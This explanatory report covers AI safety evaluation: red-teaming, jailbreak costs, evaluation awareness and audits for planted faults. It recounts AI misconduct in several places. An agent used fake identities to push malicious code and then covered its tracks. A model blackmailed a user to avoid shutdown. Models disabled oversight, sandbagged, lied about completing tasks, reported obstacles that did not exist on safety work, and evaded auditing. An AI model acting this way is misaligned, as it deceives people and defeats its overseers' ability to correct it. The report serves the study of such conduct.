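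The choice of how to score cheating mattered even more for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though METR does not consider its test reliable at that length. A run that METR excludes from its estimate of skill is still useful as evidence that the model cheats.

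### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A model can be able to do something harmful and hardly ever do it. It can also attempt something harmful and lack the skill to succeed. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, call the ability a capability and the tendency a propensity. Whether a system's safeguards would stop the harm is a separate matter again. For the insurer's assistant, the three claims need different tests:

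| Claim | Test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can find a neighbour's medical details in a claim file | Tell it to find them | Best available tools, large budget, filters off |
| The assistant tends to reveal such details | Count leaks in many ordinary conversations | Same version, instructions, permissions and filters as in real use |
| The filters stop people from getting the details | Have skilled adversaries try | Filters on, with a stated limit on the adversaries' time and tools |

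One success is enough to prove that an AI system can do a task. To measure how often the system behaves in a certain way, an insurer needs many conversations that resemble its customers' own. A test of safeguards is limited by the skill of the people trying to break them.

The easiest argument for safety is that a system lacks the ability to do harm, because then its tendencies and filters don't matter. But systems gain that ability as models improve, and the insurer's assistant has always had it because it has to read claim files to do its job.

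OpenAI's playbook explains how to test capabilities and safeguards and how to compare models, but leaves open how outsiders should test for harmful tendencies. One difficulty it mentions is that a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how the model misbehaves. OpenAI has a stake in the rules for its own examiners, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. Its stated reason, that customers are likely to use the model that way, is sound.

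### The 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026, a test of what AI models can do produced unexpected evidence about how they tend to behave. AISI was using seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had given the models access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

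AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project to solve its challenge. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm to anyone.

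In all, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
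| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21%.

The intervals also assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, where the project was hosted, explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. One run could therefore lead to several bad ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

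The 8.2% rate comes entirely from long attempts at hacking challenges, with the public versions' filters turned off, so it doesn't measure how often these models misbehave for ordinary customers. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. A hard or apparently impossible task probably makes a model more likely to break rules. AISI also can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real people. An insurer's assistant answering questions about burst pipes works under none of these conditions, and its rate could be far lower.

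The runs do refute the claim that models with ordinary safety training won't deceive strangers unless someone tells them to. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not explicitly forbidden such conduct because it had not been clear that models with this training needed to be told not to do it.

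The incident also casts some doubt on earlier tests. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation and found the problem through general network security. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### The dispute over contrived scenes

Researchers usually test for harmful tendencies by putting a model in an invented situation, because a rare fault might take years to appear in ordinary use. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

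Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains how the researchers arrived at that scene. If the model tried to email the chief executive instead, they added a line saying he was on a plane. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said they kept closing off options until the harmful one looked best. Much of the press coverage left this out.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compared such studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers at the time collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimp signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations of signs would arise by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimp, he found that its trainers had been unconsciously prompting it.

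The AISI team saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague hypotheses. In one study, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism, but they may have been obeying a forceful instruction. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test without the instruction and compare the results.

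Several evaluators defended their work to Transformer. Lynch said he had set out to show people what the danger looks like, and that the model could always have accepted its replacement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to his paper being grouped with weaker studies, since the AISI team had praised its control condition. Sören Mindermann, Lynch's co-author on the blackmail study, wished that researchers in his field had more training in experimental design, but argued that models change so quickly that fast, rough exploration will remain necessary.

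A staged test can show that a behaviour is possible, so a single case is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model would never blackmail anyone. But when researchers keep changing a scene until the model misbehaves, the rate of misbehaviour they record cannot show how often it happens in general. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that safety research should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and why it happens.

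AISI's runs weaken the objection that such scenes are too artificial to matter. AISI accidentally ruled out the legitimate solution by misconfiguring its instructions, much as Lynch's team had ruled out options on purpose, and ordinary users will sometimes set impossible tasks too. However, AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the job it had been given. This fits the view of Alex Mallen at Redwood Research, who told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat to pursue a long-term goal beyond their present task.

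A staged scene has a further weakness, which is that the model may recognise it as a test.

### Does the test measure what it is supposed to?

Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, mention online puzzle games that tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Solving a sudoku quickly is poor evidence of intelligence, even if the time is measured accurately. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how strongly a test score is evidence of what the test is meant to measure.

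To see how well AI research handles this, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, led a review from Oxford of 445 benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing language models. Twenty-nine experts examined papers from leading conferences and recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, how it did so, and how its creators justified it:

- About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example.
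- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models.
- Just over half, 53%, offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These figures describe academic papers published up to 2024, so they don't show how good AISI's or METR's tests are. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was also only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

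One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard criteria. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. Suppose the insurer's developer reports a high score on a privacy benchmark. If models' scores on that benchmark rise with their mathematics scores but have little to do with their scores on other privacy tests, it may mostly measure general skill.

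The best check is to compare the score with the outcome that matters. For the insurer, that outcome is actual leaks. If the fear is that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons, the outcome is what amateurs can do in a laboratory.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from roughly 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 4.2.

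Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to practical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models, with safety filters off, as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

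Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to tell these apart because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

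A non-significant result would occur about 95% of the time if AI had no effect and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Someone who was 80% confident that AI had no effect, and thought a doubling was the only alternative, should be 86% confident after seeing this result. The study would have needed roughly 870 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

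Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the trial supports the limited safety claim that these models probably did not triple the success of similar novices at similar tasks.

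People with more skill or determination might have got more out of the models. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Chen and colleagues cite a similar gap in software, where a METR trial found that AI tools slowed developers down, contrary to expectations.

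The trial is also out of date. For most of it, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. A buyer who wants to know about Claude Fable 5.1, released more than a year later, can't assume the same limit applies. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, so even if the trial were repeated soon, developers would probably have replaced the tested models by the time the results came out.

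## What red-teaming can establish

Red-teaming searches for the worst case, and when one attack fails the team tries another. A sample of typical conversations measures how often a fault appears when nobody is trying to cause it. The home insurer could monitor 300,000 ordinary conversations without seeing a leak, and its system could still reveal a customer's medical details to the first person who tried to steal them.

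An adversary can also raise the leak rate. Suppose the assistant never leaks in ordinary use, but a thief finds a reliable way to extract one file per conversation and uses it 1,000 times. If the assistant has a million conversations over the three months, its leak rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the insurer's limit. The insurer therefore has to decide whether its claim covers attacks.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI red-teaming has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that some researchers worry it is partly for show. A statement that experts red-teamed a system means little unless the reader knows which adversary they imitated.

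### The choice of adversary

The insurer might face at least three:

| Adversary | Access | Skill and budget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosy policyholder | One ordinary account | No special skill, one evening | Sees any detail from a neighbour's file |
| Fraud ring | Hundreds of accounts | Hired experts, three months, $50,000 | Copies 1,000 customers' records |
| Dishonest repair firm | Can add invoices to claim files | Some skill, one week | Gets the assistant to tell a customer to pay a false bill |

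A red team that imitates the policyholder learns almost nothing about how the fraud ring would attack. A red team that tests only the chat window will miss the repair firm's attack, which arrives in a document.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) lists common mistakes in choosing an adversary, such as examining only the model, overlooking easier routes to the same goal, and imagining attackers without evidence about real ones. If a thief can get the neighbour's details by phoning the insurer's call centre and pretending to be her, a red team that spends a month attacking the assistant may be addressing the smaller risk.

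Whether two results are comparable also depends on the choice of adversary. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate that is meaningful only for a stated threat model, which describes the attacker and the harm. For example, two developers can both report a 5% success rate even if one allowed the attacker a single attempt per request and the other allowed a hundred.

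### One failure, or none

If the red team gets the assistant to reveal the neighbour's details, and can do it again, the claim that this cannot happen is false, however many attempts it took. Repetition matters because the first success might have been a scoring error or details the assistant invented. By Kaur's arithmetic, if a procedure has a 1% false-positive rate for such failures, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the system being capable of it.

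One failure is much weaker evidence about how often failures happen. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer to 520 independent test prompts, and testers want to know whether its harm rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. This result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because a rate of 1 in 100 would probably have produced about five harmful answers.

A search that finds no fault shows only that this team, with this access and effort, did not find one. The effort is easy to exaggerate because, as Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a new random seed and carrying nothing over. A developer that advertises 100,000 adversarial prompts may have run only a handful of trials.

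### Success rates at a fixed budget

The most common measure in red-teaming is the share of attacks that succeed. One kind of attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models were bound to do worse on it. To test whether Astra also resisted unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI drew half of the prompts in the set from an attacker program it had not used in training. It ran the tests without the public product's filters, so the results measure only one layer of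 the defence.

A rate per attempt also doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. OpenAI reports that resistance to instructions planted in outside material, such as the repair firm's invoice, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one, or 88% at the new rate with 1,000 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some models may resist a whole family of attacks.

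OpenAI avoids this extrapolation in a separate jailbreak test, where automated attackers adjust their strategy over several turns. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A buyer can then look up the result for the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make.

### Hours and dollars to the first serious failure

AISI measures how long its experts need to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. Both attacks got the systems to answer requests about biological misuse.

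AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. The 40-fold increase is therefore evidence that some systems have become harder to break, but not that any system is unbreakable.

It also compares just two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that some other recent systems still fell to basic, widely available attacks, and that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find. More capable models were hardly more robust, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. It also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

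AISI planned to publish the report regularly, but its blog listed no second edition as of late October 2026. The published figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they predate both Fable 5 and Astra.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that generates attacks automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

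| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably above $14,000 |

FAR.AI warned that its result was "not a certificate of safety". Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, reported that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker using its toolkit, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks.

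Whether $14,000 is a lot depends on the attacker. It would deter the nosy policyholder, but a fraud ring could treat it as an ordinary business expense. Hours and dollars also measure how hard an attack is to find the first time. Once somebody shares the method, the next attacker may need only minutes, as AISI's experts did with the first system. How quickly the developer fixes known jailbreaks then matters as much as how hard they were to find.

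### Testing again after a fix

OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds on new models, which is useful because later changes can bring back a fault. Passing shows that the old attack no longer works, but not that the developer removed the cause. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, in which a model refuses particular wordings, from structural safety, in which it avoids the harm however someone asks. A developer that trains a model on the exact prompts that broke it may achieve only behavioural safety.

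A better retest therefore includes new variants of the attack and testers who haven't seen the fix. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a fix may come too late because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Red teams often aim for coverage, a full view of the ways a system can do harm, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). To judge how close they have come, they need to estimate what they missed. One method, borrowed from ecologists who use repeated captures to estimate animal populations, bases the estimate on the overlap between two independent searches.

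Suppose Team A finds 20 faults in the insurer's assistant and Team B finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. Team B found 10 of Team A's 20 faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. If its 15 faults are half of the total, there are 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. Even if every assumption holds, the counts are so small that the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

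The method assumes that each fault is equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 20 further faults that neither team has the skill to find. The teams would still report 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 30, but 25 faults would remain undiscovered instead of five.

Faults that are merely hard for both teams to find cause the same error. Suppose a system has 20 easy faults, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 18 faults, 13 of which the other team also finds, so together they find 23. The estimated total is about 25, which implies that two faults remain unfound, but the real number is 17. Easy faults make up nearly all of the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. This problem is especially likely when the teams use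 the same tools, or the same AI model to generate attacks.

The estimate can also be too high. If Team A concentrates on leaks and Team B on wrong advice, they will find few of the same faults.

Using more teams improves the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences among faults and among testers. No version can count faults that every team is certain to miss. The insurer could also plant faults and see how many the teams find, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes for ordinary software. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, however. According to the same work, such estimates also lose value when developers change the code quickly,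 because new faults appear while the teams are still counting old ones.

The insurer also can't tell how much harm to expect from the number of remaining faults alone. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) argues that the decision to release software is about users, and that estimating risk from a fault count requires knowing how people will use the product. Five faults that each affect one conversation in ten million may matter less than one that affects every flood claim. A deliberate attacker can do harm with a single fault, even one that customers rarely encounter.

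### Who may look, and whom they can tell

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that in-house evaluation is not enough. A developer's own red team is small, shares the company's assumptions and has limited time. Outsiders speak other languages, work in other trades and may notice faults that no employee would think to look for. They can help only if they are allowed to search for faults and have somewhere to report them.

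Many people who find flaws in AI systems have nowhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

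Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful output breaks most developers' terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. Security researchers often have one, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the developer's security programme excludes them. A deployer's promise may not be enough either. The insurer can authorise an attack on its assistant, but it can't waive the model supplier's terms.

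Developers have a serious security reason to restrict what researchers publish, since criminals could use a jailbreak before the company has fixed it. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. In software security, researchers have long followed a compromise, staying silent for a few months and then publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar, but would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret permanently, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Both do this kind of research and would benefit from looser rules, but permanent secrecy about jailbreaks that have been fixed is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

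Confidentiality agreements weaken the evidence available to buyers. Suppose outsiders find a serious jailbreak in 80% of weak systems and in no strong ones. If they always publish, a strong system is five times as likely as a weak one to have no published jailbreak. If confidentiality agreements suppress three-quarters of the findings, it is only 1.25 times as likely. A buyer who was 80% confident that a system was strong, and then found no published jailbreak, would become 95% confident in the first case but only 83% confident in the second.

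Liability can make developers less willing to answer reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a record of known risks might later help victims prove negligence. Government pressure can have the opposite effect. After an alleged cyber jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, Anthropic opened a reporting channel that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers about the same flaw.

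*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends one report of a flaw to everyone who needs it. Without it, a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. At its release in July, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Reports can go to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Its experts review each report and, if they see good reason, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

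Outside testing can also threaten privacy. A researcher who proves that the insurer's assistant leaks data will have seen a real customer's details, and a report that includes the conversation will expose them to more people. The insurer could offer researchers a copy of the assistant with invented customer records, as long as the copy has the same model, filters and permissions as the real one.

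## When the system can tell that it is being tested

Suppose the home insurer tests whether its assistant leaks private information by inventing a policyholder, John Sample, whose one-page claim file includes a neighbour's medical secret. A capable model may notice that he isn't a real customer and recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This weakens the test because the assistant may treat John Sample more carefully than it treats real customers.

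### Recognising a test is not the same as hiding a fault

A model that recognises a test can behave as usual, change its behaviour because of the test (for example, by taking more care), or deliberately hide a fault or an ability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, includes both recognition and changed behaviour in its definition of evaluation awareness, but evidence that a model recognised a test doesn't establish that its behaviour changed.

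Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card. In one test, Apollo gave the model an incentive to score below 50%, but it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind. However, in 52% of the samples with the incentive, the model's written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Some samples included the phrase "sandbagging/deception eval". Without the incentive, the share was 0%, so the incentive itself probably led the model to recognise the test.

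GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to underperform on purpose, or it may have recognized the test. Its errors help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Even if all of them fell in the 48% of samples where the model showed no sign of knowing it was being tested, it still scored about 99% on those samples, assuming every sample counts equally.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so counting how often models mention tests can underestimate how often they recognise them.

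Greater awareness of being tested didn't make GPT-5.5 behave better in every test. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of this awareness in 22.1% of all GPT-5.5 samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### When awareness changes behaviour

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise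 a test.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. That makes sense, because a model looking for planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

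In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective improved their results substantially, and telling them a wrong one made the results substantially worse. The comparison with real use is less certain, because the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones. Even so, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. The test could therefore help a buyer choose between two models even if it gave the wrong failure rate for both.

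Other experiments support the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that models also differ in how strongly they react. It used a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting chance to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

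At those rates, ten independent runs without the extra line would show no cheating by Fable 5.2 about 2% of the time, and ten runs with it would show none 48% of the time. The result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the wording that had looked most telling in earlier experiments. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its good record in obvious honeypots may not carry over to other work.

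Anthropic checks both what its models write and their internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a model grader scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% of Mythos 5.1's.

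That is evidence of changed behaviour, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the change. The audit understated Mythos 5.2's faults if awareness made the model more careful, but it may have overstated them if the model misjudged the purpose of the tests, as OpenAI's models did.

### Evidence of deliberate hiding

Some models have underperformed on purpose. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes did so to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one transcript in which the model had several submissions with unfairly good scores and chose a worse one to look less suspicious. Both cases include evidence of the model's motive, which a low score alone would not provide.

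The behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Researchers noticed that on safety work it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that they then gave it matched programming tasks. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the tasks looked like safety research and about 16% when they looked like work on capabilities. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

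Marcus Williams, quoted in the same post, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Customers would lose the same work either way, but a developer needs to know the reason to fix the problem. The case also shows that a model may conceal poor effort without any sign that it thinks it is being tested.

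### What a clean result is worth

How much a buyer can learn from a pass depends on the test's detection power (the share of unsafe systems it catches) and its false-alarm rate:

likelihood ratio = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − detection power)

Suppose a buyer is 80% confident that a system is safe, and the system passes a test that catches only 30% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Because 70% of unsafe systems also pass, a safe system is only about 1.29 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.7). Passing therefore raises the buyer's confidence to only 84%.

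| Detection power | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 80% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 84% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 88% |
| 80% | 4.5 | 95% |
| 95% | 18 | 99% |

Evaluation awareness can make a strong test weak. Suppose the insurer's test catches 80% of the unsafe assistants that take John Sample for a real customer, but only 5% of those that recognise him as invented. If two-thirds of unsafe assistants recognise him, the test catches 30% of them overall. Repeating it would catch few more, because an assistant that recognised him the first time will probably do so again.

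Awareness of being tested can also cause false alarms. If 30% of safe assistants failed because they mistook the test's purpose, they would pass only as often as unsafe ones, and the insurer would learn nothing from a pass.

### Looking for faults that researchers planted

Nobody can measure detection power on real hidden faults, because nobody knows how many there are. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault and give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is. The share of planted faults that the investigators find estimates detection power. If some models have no planted fault, researchers can also measure false alarms.

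In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers taught a model about errors in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data.

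Anthropic's risk report describes several later exercises:

| Models with planted faults | Concealment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with instructions to behave oddly | Varied by fault | Automated audit found 7 of 10 faults |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misbehaviour learned in realistic training | Automated audit rated all four below normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic | No explicit training to hide it | A person and an automated auditor found all three, and flagged neither of two harmless models |
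| A model that used a memory file to evade auditing | Fault appeared only after repeated use of the file | Audit missed it |

Even the ten faults in Sonnet 3.5 give only a rough estimate of the audit's detection power. The audit found seven, which is compatible with a power of about 40% to 89%, and the estimate applies only to faults of that kind. One of the three it missed was a passive form of research sandbagging that investigators could confuse with ordinary weakness, and Astra presents the same difficulty.

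*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Direct questions don't reveal the behaviour in any of the models. The researchers also built an AI agent that audits the models with different sets of tools. Tools that worked well alone were less effective when the agent used them, so an assessor has to measure how well the whole investigation detects hidden behaviours rather than infer this from the quality of one tool.

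As in ordinary software, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model altered by extra training with a reference version and finds that the changes are concentrated in a small part of the model's weights. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may not leave such a clear trace.

### The fault that Anthropic's audit missed

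The memory-file exercise is the most relevant to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic used the exercise to test the audit methods it relied on at the time. The model inserted bugs into code only after someone had used it in several separate sessions with the same memory file, so an auditor who starts each conversation afresh would never see the behaviour.

This exercise may make the audit look worse than it is. Anthropic chose the fault because audits would struggle to find it. It also found that its monitoring of real use would catch the bugs, and that its training monitors flagged the data used to create the fault. A single miss can't show that the audit is poor at finding faults, since even an audit that caught 80% of hidden faults would miss one in five.

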